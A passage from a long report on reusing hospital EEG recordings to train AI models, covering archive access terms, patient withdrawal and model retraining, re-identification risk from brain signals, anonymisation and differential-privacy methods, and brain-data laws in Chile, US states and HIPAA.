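| Recordings | 26,846, from 2002 to 2017 | 284,341, from 2003 to 2024 |
| Patients | 14,987 in one count | 108,341 |
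| Linked information | Age and sex; searches of reports on request | Reports for 73% of patients, plus clinical notes, diagnoses, medications and race |
| Who may apply | People with an address at an institution | Credentialed researchers who meet set criteria |
| Commercial use | Allowed as technology development | Needs a separate agreement |
| Access | Users download a copy | Users work on a cloud platform |

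The Temple and Harvard archives both forbid users to re-identify patients or share the data. Harvard users must also report any identifying details they find. Sun and colleagues shifted the dates in the records but kept the intervals between them, so researchers can still follow a patient over time. The Registry of Open Data on AWS lists the *Harvard Electroencephalography Database* under a restricted health data licence. Its entry for a related collection, *Brain Data Science Database 2*, gives the same licence and limits use to non-commercial research.

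Harvard has more reason to be strict because its records contain far more about each patient. The median patient has 191 diagnosis codes and 46 medication entries, and an unusual combination of these could identify someone even without a name.

The extra detail also makes the Harvard database more useful for testing bias. About 8,600 of its patients are recorded as Black, which is probably enough to detect a ten-point gap in sensitivity for a common abnormality. Only about 150 are recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native, too few for the same test even if all had abnormal recordings. The published race categories add up to 81% of patients, so race is apparently missing for about a fifth.

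Strict access also has drawbacks. Hanley and colleagues point out that applications and unclear criteria favour institutions with lawyers and administrators. A small hospital in a poor country might get Temple's data in two days but struggle to qualify for Harvard's. The separate commercial agreements also require a lot of trust in whoever approves them. The paper discloses that one of its senior authors co-founded Beacon Biosignals, a company that analyses EEGs. This doesn't mean the company uses the database, but publishing a list of commercial agreements would let patients see who does.

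If developers followed the strictest-terms rule, a company that mixed Temple and Harvard recordings could not sell the resulting model without Harvard's agreement. Many companies would probably train on Temple recordings alone, so the rule could push commercial development towards the archive with the weaker conditions.

### What would patients accept?

To support their concern about trust, Hanley and colleagues cite a systematic review by Baines and colleagues (2024) of people's willingness to share health data. The review covers health data in general, so it may be a poor guide to how patients feel about sharing brain recordings. Patients might consider these more private than other health data, or they might find a page of EEG traces less revealing than a psychiatric history.

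Past disputes show that people who agree to research can still care what their samples are used for. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for research they understood to be about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. Arizona State University paid $700,000 in 2010 to settle the case.

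Reusing patient recordings also raises the question of whether patients should share in any profits. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a patient sued after his doctor helped turn his cells into a patented product. Hanley and colleagues cite the case because the court refused to treat the cells as his property. But the court also ruled that he could sue his doctor for not disclosing a financial interest, which suggests patients may have a stronger claim to information than to a share of the profits.

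A hospital could ask its own EEG patients whether they agree to the reuse of their recordings. About 385 answers would estimate the share who agree to within five percentage points, if the respondents were typical of all patients. The survey should ask separately about university research, a company making a seizure detector, and a company making a consumer headset, because a single question about "research" would not show whether agreement depends on the use, which is central to the debate. It should also compare answers by age and ethnic group, so that the hospital knows before starting an opt-out system whether one group is much more likely to refuse and could end up underrepresented.

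### Withdrawing a recording after training

If a patient objects later, Temple would first have to use its offline key to find the right recording. Without the key, nobody could easily tell which file to remove.

Temple could then delete the file from the archive, but not from thousands of users' computers. It could ask users on its mailing list to delete their copies. The download command in its instructions adds and updates files but doesn't delete local copies of files Temple has removed, unless the user adds an option. Old copies also stay in use. *Get a New Perspective on EEG* used a version its team had downloaded for other projects in January 2019. Removal is easier on Harvard's cloud platform, where deleting a file stops most future access at once.

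The trained models are the hardest part. Training updates the network's weights after each small batch of recordings:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient(old weights, batch)

The gradient shows how changing each weight would change the error on that batch. Each later step starts from weights that earlier batches have altered, so leaving out one patient's recording would have changed every step after it, and a developer can't simply subtract that patient's contribution after training.

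The only certain way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. Doing this after every request would be very expensive for a foundation model, although a developer could collect requests and leave those patients out of the next version. A developer could also divide the patients into ten groups, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If a patient withdrew, the developer would then retrain only one model, at about a tenth of the cost. But each model would learn from only a tenth of the patients, which loses much of the benefit of a large archive. Faster methods adjust the trained model's weights to weaken a recording's influence, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed all of it.

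Retraining the original model also doesn't change the products already built on it. A hospital may be using a version that a manufacturer adapted years earlier, and replacing the model in a medical device means testing the device again.

Leaving one of the 14,987 patients out of the training data would probably reduce a model's accuracy very little. The effect may be larger for a patient with a rare disease, whose recording is the most valuable to researchers and the most likely to stand out.

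Letting patients object is much easier before the recording leaves the hospital. The hospital could include a notice with the EEG result, hold the recording for three months and release it only if the patient has not objected.

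## Identifying people from their EEG, and removing what identifies them

Temple's staff removed the names from their recordings but left the waveforms, which differ from person to person. Researchers have matched recordings of the same person made more than a year apart. A match identifies that person only if one of the recordings is already linked to a name.

### Where the personal pattern comes from

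Each electrode picks up a mixture of many brain sources, and the mixture depends on the folds of a person's cortex and the thickness of their skull. Genes also influence the signal. According to *The Time-Robustness Analysis of Individual Identification Based on Resting-State EEG*, research on individual differences in the EEG goes back to the 1960s, and later work confirmed the link with genetics. Blinks and muscle activity also contribute to the signal.

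Electrode positions, impedance and the amplifier also affect the recording, but these effects are specific to the session rather than the person. A model trained and tested on parts of the same recording can therefore do well by recognising the session. *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques* (Kumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 60 people in which the error rate rose from 5.34% within a session to 22.0% between sessions two weeks apart.

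Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, distinguish re-identification from singling out, which means only telling one person's data apart from everyone else's. They complain that many papers use the word "identification" after showing only that brain data are distinctive. Data protection officers may then conclude that anyone can put a name to a recording.

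Wu, Ramdas and Wehbe (2020) describe in *Brainprints* how someone could put a name to an anonymous brain recording. In their example, a university lab records its own members for a pilot study and publishes the data without names. A year later, one member moves to another city and joins a hospital study of early Alzheimer's disease, which also publishes its recordings. If a recording from each study match, and only one lab member moved to that city, anyone who knows the lab can work out which member has Alzheimer's.

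### Choosing, verifying and searching

Accuracy figures for EEG identification come from different tasks, and a good result in one may mean little in another. These are the standard definitions in biometrics, as *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) gives them:

- In closed-set identification, the system holds a reference recording from everyone who could appear and picks the closest. It always names somebody, and guessing among 20 people is right 5% of the time.
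- In verification, the system compares a new recording with the reference of one claimed person and accepts or rejects it.
- In open-set search, the system compares a recording with everyone in a collection and must also recognise when the person is not there.

Verification can accept the wrong person (a false match) or reject the right one. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but rejects the right person more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of these two errors are equal.

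Using a named headset recording to find that customer's hospital file requires an open-set search, the hardest of these tasks. Most experiments test one of the other two.

### The main experiments

In a paper revised in 2021, Wu and colleagues call these personal patterns "brainprints". They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, rather than EEG. In two datasets of only four people each, they compared recordings from different sessions and matched 72% to 99% of them to the right person, depending on the feature used. Guessing would match 25%. They also tested 77 people who rested and then did a memory task on the same day. They identified 77% of these people using correlations between sensors, but only 16% and 23% using the other two features. A later MEG study, *Identifying individuals from their brain natural frequency fingerprints*, correctly matched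 20 of 27 people, with up to 1,696 days between sessions.

The table shows closed-set results for EEG, all from separate sessions. The first three come from earlier studies that Kumar and colleagues review.

| Study | People | Time between sessions | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, movement tasks | 9 | 1 year | 65–78% |
| Earlier study, resting with eyes closed | 20 | 12–15 months | 88% |
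| Earlier study, resting with eyes closed | 45 | 1 week to 16 months | 91.4% |
| Kumar and colleagues, volunteers | 30 | Not specified | 86.4% |
| Kumar and colleagues, Temple patients | 920 | Not specified | 35.9% |

Kumar and colleagues used nine channels for both groups, but the groups differed in more than size. The volunteers were healthy and did set tasks in a laboratory, while the patients had ordinary clinical recordings. The drop from 86.4% to 35.9% therefore has several possible causes. Still, 35.9% is about 330 times better than guessing among 920 people, so clinical recordings clearly contain a personal pattern.

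*Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025) is probably the largest test of verification across sessions. They used 6,007 sessions from 345 people, who memorised words while wearing one of three medical-grade headsets. The equal error rate was 6.7% when the sessions were a day apart and 14.3% after a year. Fallahi and colleagues conclude that EEG still falls short of industry standards for logging in.

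The EEG patterns that identify a person seem to drift over time. *Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints* also reports that identification accuracy among ten people fell as the gap between recordings grew, over gaps of at most four weeks. This drift protects patients a little, but an attacker with several recordings of the same person can train a model on all of them to find what stays constant.

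Most of these volunteers were healthy, and illness could change the results. An unusual discharge might make a patient easier to recognise, but an intermittent one might make two recordings of the same patient look less alike. *EEG-Based Biometric verification in Epilepsy*, published in 2026, is the first benchmark of verification in people with epilepsy under both matching and differing stimuli.

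### Searching 15,000 people

High accuracy among twenty volunteers says little about an archive, because every additional person is another chance of a false match:

expected wrong candidates = false-match rate × number of other people

Suppose a system has a false-match rate of 0.1%, far lower than the error rates above. In a group of 20 volunteers, each search would produce 0.02 wrong candidates on average, so 98% of searches would produce none. In an archive of 15,000 people, about the size of Temple's, each search would produce about 15 wrong candidates. In the Harvard database, which has 108,341 patients, each search would produce about 108.

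If the system also recognises the right person half the time at that threshold, and that person is among the 15,000, about one candidate in 31 is correct. If the person has only a 1% chance of being in the archive, about one candidate in 3,000 is correct.

At the equal error rates Fallahi and colleagues measured, the same search would return about 1,000 wrong candidates for recordings a day apart and 2,100 for recordings a year apart. An attacker could reduce these numbers by choosing a stricter threshold and using more of the signal. Fallahi and colleagues cut the error rate by about 40% by using four seconds of EEG instead of one, and a routine clinical recording is far longer than four seconds.

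Ordinary patient details help an attacker much more. Temple publishes each patient's age and sex. If 15,000 patients were spread evenly over 60 years of age and two sexes, only 125 would share both with the attacker's target. The search would return 0.125 wrong candidates on average, and if the target were in the archive, about 80% of candidates would be correct. A known appointment date could narrow the group further, perhaps to one patient, without analyzing the EEG. Removing exact ages and dates is probably the easiest protection an archive can add, although rounding ages too coarsely would make it harder to compare a model's accuracy between age groups.

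A hospital could measure the risk in its own archive by treating each returning patient's first recording as the named reference, searching the archive for the second, and counting the right and wrong candidates.

### How likely is a link today?

Pernet and colleagues asked brain-imaging experts to rate 34 types of data on a five-point scale. Raw EEG scored 2 for the likelihood of re-identification and 3 for singling out, and the EEG's frequency spectrum scored 2.5 and 4. The consensus was that both are "distinctive", meaning that they can single a person out but pose no obvious risk of re-identification, mainly because no public database links brain recordings to names. The paper also cites estimates for brain scans with the face removed, where identification accuracy fell as the number of possible matches grew, from 9.6% among 157 to 0.8% among 6,500 and 0.03% among 865,000.

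*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (2025) correctly matched 85% of heart signals (ECGs) from 109 people. Ziyu Wang, a co-author, told Help Net Security in *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets* that the risk is currently lower for EEG because its datasets are smaller and more varied, but will probably grow as consumer devices spread.

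These judgements are reasonable for a stranger with an internet connection, but less reassuring for a headset company, which may hold named recordings of its customers and can apply to download Temple's archive. Temple's terms forbid re-identification, so patients have contractual protection even where technical barriers might fail. Matching recordings from a consumer headset to those from a hospital machine would still be difficult. Fallahi and colleagues found that matching across devices was feasible when they trained the network on people who had used both, and that reducing the number of channels from 93 to as few as four raised the error by a relatively small amount.

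The experts' ratings also exclude people with visible abnormalities of the skull or brain, such as tumours and strokes, though many hospital EEG patients have them. Pernet and colleagues think the ratings may extend to epilepsy if the accompanying medical details are limited. Only four people took part in the group discussion that covered EEG, and researchers who depend on shared data have some stake in an answer that permits sharing.

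Many clinical EEG files also contain a heart (ECG) channel, which neurologists use to recognise heartbeat artefact. Smartwatches already collect heart recordings linked to people's names, so an attacker might find it easier to match the heartbeat than the brain signal. This is an inference from the ECG work and would need testing on EEG files.

### Reading health from an EEG

A company that knows whose recording it has can run a model on it to learn about the customer's health. This risk is separate from that of being identified, and hiding identities in a hospital archive does nothing to prevent it.

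Scanlon, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *What your brain activity says about you*, reviewed 43 studies that used machine learning to detect disorders from EEGs of people resting or asleep. The studies covered 36 disorders, including autism, Parkinson's disease, depression, alcohol use disorder and insomnia:

| | Resting EEG | Sleep EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 26 | 17 |
| Average recording used | 4.7 minutes | 5.3 hours |
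| Average number of channels | 34.3 | 3.4 |
| Average of the best accuracies | 85.7% | 90.3% |
| Rated high quality | 23 studies | 7 studies |

The averages overstate what a company could learn from ordinary customers. Each study contributed its best result, and most had about as many ill people as healthy ones. Scanlon and colleagues point out that only about 4.4% of the world's population has a depressive disorder. If a model had 85.7% sensitivity and specificity, only 22% of the customers it flagged as depressed would be depressed. People also often have several disorders at once, and only one of the studies dealt with this. The reviewers conclude that detecting disorders blindly from public EEG data is currently "not easily possible".

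Even an unreliable label can harm a customer if an insurer or employer acts on it, and the customer may never find out. Some of the traits are also very private. Scanlon and colleagues mention a study outside their review that distinguished homosexual from heterosexual men with up to 83% accuracy.

Health traits and identity also leak differently from EEG foundation models. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) examines the internal representations that three such models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, produce from a recording. Linking a representation to a person requires a reference recording from that person, but a model can learn to recognise a trait such as a disease from some people and then look for it in others. In the audit, both leaks were much stronger than membership inference, which means working out whether someone's recording was in a dataset. This somewhat reduces the concern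 that a headband company could infer which customers had joined an epilepsy study.

### Tools that alter the recording

Several groups have built software that rewrites an EEG to remove what identifies the person. Mehlman and Narayanan, in *Task-Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking*, call theirs SAFE. One network compresses the recording into a set of features, another switches off the features that reveal identity, and a third rebuilds an EEG from the rest. During training, two more networks read the rebuilt signal. One performs the intended task, such as detecting a movement, and the other tries to recognise the person. Training minimises:

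loss = a × task error + b × change in the signal + c × change in the task network's output − d × identity error

The minus sign rewards the software for making the identity network fail.

NEMO, a three-year German project that ended in December 2025, used a similar approach. Fraunhofer IDMT, which coordinated the project, announced the results in *EEG without “Brainprint”*. Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) describe NEMO's anonymiser in *Bridging Privacy and Utility* and test it on sleep recordings from 35 healthy people.

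Both groups first tested an attacker who had learned to recognise people from the original recordings, then one who had learned from anonymised recordings. An attacker could make these by running recordings of known people through the same tool. The last column shows accuracy at the intended task before and after anonymisation, with the task model retrained on anonymised data.

| Tool and task | People | Identified before | After: attacker trained on originals | After: attacker trained on anonymised data | Task accuracy |
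|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, hand movement | 105 | 95.6% | 1.7% | 12.2% | 82.8% → 81.0% |
| SAFE, alcoholism | 121 | 87.6% | 1.1% | 14.6% | 67.7% → 64.6% |
| SAFE, imagined movement | 52 | 99.7% | 3.3% | 64.5% | 66.9% → 64.2% |
| SAFE, imagined movement | 9 | 99.1% | 18.6% | 68.6% | 49.4% → 46.7% |
| NEMO, sleep stages | 35 | 86% | 3.0% | 65% | 78% → 77% |

Both tools look almost perfect against the unprepared attacker, but the prepared attacker still identified about 65% of the recordings in three of the five tests. That result is hard to reconcile with Fraunhofer IDMT's announcement that only the characteristics needed for sleep staging remained recognisable.

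This may be partly because Fuhrmeister and colleagues kept the identity network fixed while training NEMO's anonymiser, so the anonymiser only had to fool that one network. Mehlman and Narayanan kept retraining their identity network, but two of their datasets remained poorly protected. They also did not test an attacker who can inspect SAFE's inner workings.

The identification rates come from easier conditions than linking a person's recordings between hospitals. SAFE's attackers saw different moments from the same people's recordings. Fuhrmeister and colleagues describe a stratified 80–20 split of the data, which probably put parts of the same night in both sets. Both the original and the anonymised recordings would probably be harder to identify across sessions.

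The loss of accuracy is small only if the hospital retrains its model on anonymised recordings. When Mehlman and Narayanan took an alcoholism detector trained on original recordings and ran it on anonymised ones, its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. A hospital would therefore need to test an existing product on anonymised recordings before using it with them.

Another approach adds a small learned disturbance to each person's recordings. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, tested a published version on nine people. It reduced one neural network's identification rate from 68.7% to 8.5%, but had almost no effect on attackers who used covariance, a measure of how the channels vary together. The best of those attackers still identified people at a rate of 90.8%.

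Muhaimin and Nagarajan's own method targets covariance. It moves each person's average covariance to the average for the whole group, then equalizes how widely each person's values spread around it. In the same nine people, the best covariance attacker's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 15.6%, close to the 11.1% expected from guessing, while accuracy at detecting imagined movements fell by 7 points. Among 54 people, the attacker's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 9.9%, and movement-detection accuracy fell by 2.1 points. These attackers had been trained on protected recordings but did not have the fitted transform. A network that used the waveform directly still identified 83.3% of the recordings in the smaller group and 38.1% in the larger one. The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses, but it is unknown whether they can be combined.

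Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method is also unsuitable for most diagnosis in its present form, because it discards everything outside 8 to 30 Hz, including the slow activity that neurologists look for in dementia and many other brain disorders.

### Removing the person and keeping the disease

These tools mostly preserved information that changes within a recording, such as the sleep stage or an imagined movement. A tool can keep that information while removing whatever stays constant about the person. But a diagnosis usually stays constant throughout a recording, as identity does, so the same process could also remove signs of the diagnosis.

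Information theory makes the conflict exact. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Within a fixed group of patients, knowing who someone is also settles their diagnosis, so:

I(recording; diagnosis) ≤ I(recording; identity)

A recording with no information about identity would therefore have none about the diagnosis. An ideal tool would keep only the diagnosis. In SAFE's alcoholism dataset of 121 people, an attacker who knew only whether the person had alcoholism would pick correctly about 2 times in 121, or 1.7%. The prepared attacker picked correctly 14.6% of the time, so SAFE left much more identifying information than the diagnosis alone, and better tools are possible.

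The conflict gets worse when an archive has to serve many purposes. Ten independent yes-or-no traits, each splitting the patients evenly, would divide 15,000 people into 1,024 groups of about 15. An archive that keeps every medically useful detail for a foundation model will therefore also keep much of what identifies each patient. Anonymising a copy for one stated task is more realistic.

The tests of SAFE included only one health condition, alcoholism, and Fuhrmeister and colleagues studied only healthy people. Neither paper reports whether the anonymised signals still reveal age or sex, which a model can use as shortcuts but also to estimate what is normal for a patient. Developers should also check whether anonymisation reduces accuracy more for some patient groups than for others.

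Fuhrmeister and colleagues suggest using their method to find the most identifiable people and leave them out of a data release. Most of the people who stood out in their tests were older. In a hospital archive, the most identifiable people might be patients with unusual EEGs, and many archives already lack such patients.

### Leaving the recordings in the hospital

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their recordings. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends back the adjusted weights. A central server then averages them, usually giving larger hospitals more influence:

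shared weights = sum over hospitals of (patients at the hospital / all patients) × the hospital's weights

The server sends the averaged model back to the hospitals, and the cycle repeats. The recordings stay unaltered, so signs of disease, age and sex remain available for training, and each hospital can compare the model's accuracy between its own patient groups. However, equipment or labelling can differ so much between hospitals that the averaged model fits none of them well. A hospital can measure this by comparing the averaged model with one trained only on its own patients.

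Federated learning alone doesn't stop someone who knows the method from extracting information about patients. Pernet and colleagues warn that the shared weights and outputs can still leak information and need checking. An update based on very few patients is the most revealing, because their recordings account for all of the change.

Sending a network's internal features in place of the EEG recordings can still reveal who was recorded. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) describes a network trained for a task other than identifying people, whose features identified people across sessions 48% of the time in a group of 15, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Deleting 12 identity-related directions from the features reduced how much they revealed about identity.

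### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any result can depend on one person. A procedure M, such as training a model with added random noise, is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, so a claim of differential privacy means little without the value of ε. At ε = 0, no person's data can affect the result, which would make the result useless. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular patient is in the training data. At ε = 1, seeing the model can raise this estimate to at most 2.7%. At ε = 10, the limit is 99.6%, which is hardly any protection.

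The definition must also apply to each person rather than each recording. A guarantee of ε = 1 per recording weakens to ε = 3 for a patient with three recordings.

Unlike the tools that rewrite an EEG, differential privacy holds even against an attacker who knows every detail of the method except the random numbers, but the noise it adds can overwhelm the signal. A standard way to protect a published value is to add noise in proportion to Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data could change the result. Muhaimin and Nagarajan tried this on covariances from individual stretches of EEG, where Δ was 44 and the values were around 1/22. At ε = 1, the noise is roughly a thousand times larger than the values. Accuracy at telling apart four imagined movements fell to between 29% and 36%, where guessing gives 25%. Noise this large would presumably also hide signs of disease, age and sex.

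Adding noise while training a model works better, because the noise is spread across thousands of patients. At each step, the software limits how much any one patient can change the model's weights, then adds noise to the total. The model can still learn patterns common to many patients, because their effects on the weights add up, but the noise may hide a pattern found in only 50. Differential privacy could therefore widen the accuracy gap for people with rare diseases and for small ethnic groups.

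Differential privacy is much easier to apply to a table of test results. If a hospital publishes a model's sensitivity in a group of 25 patients with abnormal recordings, the noise added at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The sampling error for that group is already about 8 points if sensitivity is 80%, and the noise would raise the total to about 10. With 1,000 patients, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 0.14 points.

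## Brain-data laws in the Americas and the limits of US health privacy law

Technical protections leave some chance that someone will link a recording to a patient, so patients also depend on legal limits on what hospitals and companies may do with it. Since 2021, Chile and six US states have adopted special protection for brain data, mostly with consumer headsets in mind. An older health privacy law governs US hospitals' EEGs and allows a hospital to remove the names from a recording and let a company train a model on it without asking the patient.

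### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, bought an Insight headset from Emotiv, which later trained a foundation model on Temple's recordings. According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), he accepted the company's terms when he opened an account and again when he linked the headset to it. He chose the free licence, which didn't let him export his own recordings, while Emotiv stored them in its cloud. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that he had helped initiate the 2021 constitutional amendment that requires special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it.

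Girardi complained that Emotiv kept users' brain data for scientific and historical research even after they closed their accounts. He argued that this exposed him to re-identification, hacking and unauthorised reuse. Emotiv replied that he had given express consent, that the risks were hypothetical, and that he had never asked it to delete anything. It also said its research data were fully anonymised, encrypted and stored apart from personal details. Chilean law treats data that nobody can link to an identifiable person as statistics, which fall outside the data protection act, so Emotiv claimed it could keep the research data.

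In August 2023 the court overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. The ruling was unanimous, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The court held that Emotiv, in its argument about anonymisation, had overlooked an earlier requirement. A separate Chilean law requires prior, express and informed consent for scientific research on people. The court reasoned that customers do not give that consent, even tacitly, by accepting a product's terms, and that a company needs specific consent stating the purpose of the research.

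The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset, and told the health and customs authorities to evaluate the device. Girardi had also asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy and to stop sales in Chile until the policy changed, but the court ordered neither.

The reasoning on consent would set a very demanding standard if courts applied it to hospital archives. Removing patients' names would not replace their consent, and consent to unspecified "future research" might be too vague.

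But the ruling is a weak precedent for hospitals. Chilean judgments bind only the parties to the case. The court based its finding that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights on the sale of the headset without all the necessary authorisations or a health evaluation, not on research use. It is also debatable whether a law on human research covers analysis of existing recordings. The deletion order covers information in Emotiv's cloud and portals but does not mention models trained on it.

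The health authority completed its evaluation in 2024 and found that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and was therefore outside the authority's ordinary jurisdiction. Stanford Law School argues that this leaves nobody clearly in charge of the scores and profiles that software derives from brain signals. As of April 2026, a bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies.

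### Six US states

Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists five state brain-data laws: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware became the sixth state on 2 September 2026, when its governor signed the bill described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

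The last column refers to HIPAA, the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act.

| State | In force | Which data | Consent | Health exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Central or peripheral nervous system, if used or intended to identify someone | Opt-in | Patient information under HIPAA |
| California | 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system, unless inferred from non-neural information | None needed, but consumers can limit some uses | Patient information under HIPAA or state medical privacy law |
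| Montana | 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Separate consent for secondary uses and transfers to third parties | Patient information under HIPAA |
| Connecticut | 2026 | Central nervous system only | Opt-in | Providers under HIPAA and their vendors |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, plus inferences that reveal a sensitive trait | Opt-in | Patient information under HIPAA, in the act that the new law amends |
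| Vermont | January 2028 | Central nervous system only | Opt-in, with separate consent for sale | Patient information under HIPAA, health care parts of providers, and their vendors |

An EEG measures central nervous system activity, so it meets the basic definition in all of these laws. Colorado's extra condition could exclude recordings from many headsets. A company that measures attention and never tries to recognise its customers could argue that its recordings don't qualify, although Colorado has other protections for data that reveal a health condition.

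The consent rules differ more. In California, a company can collect brain data without asking, and the customer must act to limit its use. Vermont's law goes furthest on secondary use. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that the company needs consent and the use must also be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose of collection. If a customer buys a headband to practise concentrating, the company could probably use the recordings to improve that product, but it could not simply license them to drug researchers or use them to train another company's model. A company might try to get round this by listing those uses among its purposes from the start. Cooley treats whether that would work as an open question.

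Vermont's law applies to any company that handles sensitive data from at least 3,000 consumers in a year, whatever its revenue. But only the attorney general can enforce it.

The health exemptions matter most to hospitals. Ceribell handles patients' recordings for hospitals, so that work would mostly fall under HIPAA instead of these laws. Colorado, California and Connecticut also exempt patient information de-identified to HIPAA's standard. A headset company that downloads de-identified hospital recordings may therefore have fewer duties to those patients than to its own customers.

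### California and Congress in 2026

California considered several other bills. One of them, SB 44, would have required companies to use data from brain-computer interfaces only for the purpose for which they collected it, and to delete it once they had achieved that purpose, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44 (Umberg)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 44* (2025) lists the bill as having failed on 2 February 2026.

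The Governor of California signed another bill, AB 1883, into law on 30 September (*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). From January 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect neural data, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. In August, LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* described an exception for data used for safety. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) gives a stricter reading of the final text, under which employers may use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools fall outside the ban.

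AB 1883 protects employees rather than patients, but it could prevent one misuse of patients' recordings. Hanley and colleagues imagine a clinical model that a surveillance firm later adapts to track workers' stress. A California employer could not lawfully collect the brain data needed to run the adapted model, even if the original model was trained legally.

Under another law the governor signed, companies that make software to support clinical decisions must make reasonable efforts to limit any bias they know about or could foresee. If bias includes differences by age, autoSCORE's lower sensitivity in children would be a known bias, because Holberg published it.

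In September 2025, three Democratic US senators proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how to govern brain data but would not itself give patients or consumers new rights. The bill had apparently not become law by November 2026, when Antonopoulos wrote in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that federal protection rested on the FTC's existing powers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it works case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

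### What HIPAA allows without asking the patient

HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers most US hospitals and the vendors that handle patient information for them. It protects a recording as long as the recording counts as identifiable.

Under HIPAA, a hospital can use a recording for treatment without the patient's permission, such as by sending the EEG to a neurologist elsewhere or running it through seizure detection software. It also needs no permission for "health care operations", which include assessing quality, training staff and creating de-identified data. It can therefore use its own patients' recordings to compare a program's sensitivity in children and adults when deciding whether to keep the program. If the main aim is to produce general knowledge, the work counts as research, and the hospital needs each patient's written permission (an "authorisation") or a waiver like the one Temple's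 ethics board probably granted.

A vendor that analyses recordings for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement. It may use identifiable recordings only as the agreement allows, and the agreement generally cannot allow uses that HIPAA forbids the hospital. One exception covers the vendor's "management and administration". The rule doesn't define that phrase, and training a product for other customers fits it poorly, though a vendor might argue that it includes improving its product. A careful hospital would settle in the agreement whether the vendor may use recordings for this purpose.

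The de-identification clause is probably the most important one for patients, because a vendor may de-identify recordings for its own use only if the agreement permits it. When the agreement ends, the vendor must return or destroy identifiable recordings where feasible, but this duty doesn't apply to de-identified ones. A licence that continues after the agreement ends, like Ceribell's, is therefore much easier to reconcile with HIPAA if it covers only de-identified recordings.

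An authorisation must state what information the hospital will share, with whom, for what purpose and until when. The patient can revoke it, but this doesn't undo what the recipient has already done in reliance on it. An authorisation for research can cover future studies if it describes them well enough for the patient to expect them. Hospitals generally cannot require patients to sign an authorisation to receive treatment.

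### Two ways to de-identify a recording

Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove the same 18 types of identifier that Temple's team removed. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains. Sex, race, ages up to 89 and an amplifier's make and model can stay, but a cautious hospital would remove the amplifier's serial number because device serial numbers are on the list. Safe Harbor therefore doesn't prevent researchers from comparing accuracy between patient groups or machines.

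The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", given other information the recipient could reasonably obtain, and must document the analysis. A headset company with named recordings of its customers could therefore pose a higher risk than a university laboratory. A public archive has to assume that either might download its recordings.

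The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically. Suppose an archive holds recordings of 15,000 patients, and a headset company has named recordings of 1 in 1,000 of them and can correctly match half of those. The average patient's risk of being identified is 0.05%, but the company would identify seven or eight people. An expert could reasonably judge the risk by the individual probability or by the expected number of people harmed, and the two can lead to different decisions.

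### From bedside to training set

A recording can go from a hospital bed to a commercial training set without the patient's permission:

| Step | Basis under HIPAA | Patient's authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff record the EEG and a neurologist reads it | Treatment | Not needed |
| The hospital sends it to a vendor's server for analysis | Treatment, with a business associate agreement | Not needed |
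| The vendor de-identifies it, as the agreement permits | De-identification | Not needed |
| The vendor trains a product on it or sells it to another developer | HIPAA no longer applies | Not needed |

The patient's authorisation becomes necessary if the recording leaves this path while it is still identifiable:

| Use of an identifiable recording | Patient's authorisation |
|---|---|
| The hospital sells it to a developer | Needed, with narrow exceptions |
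| The vendor trains a product for other customers | Probably needed |
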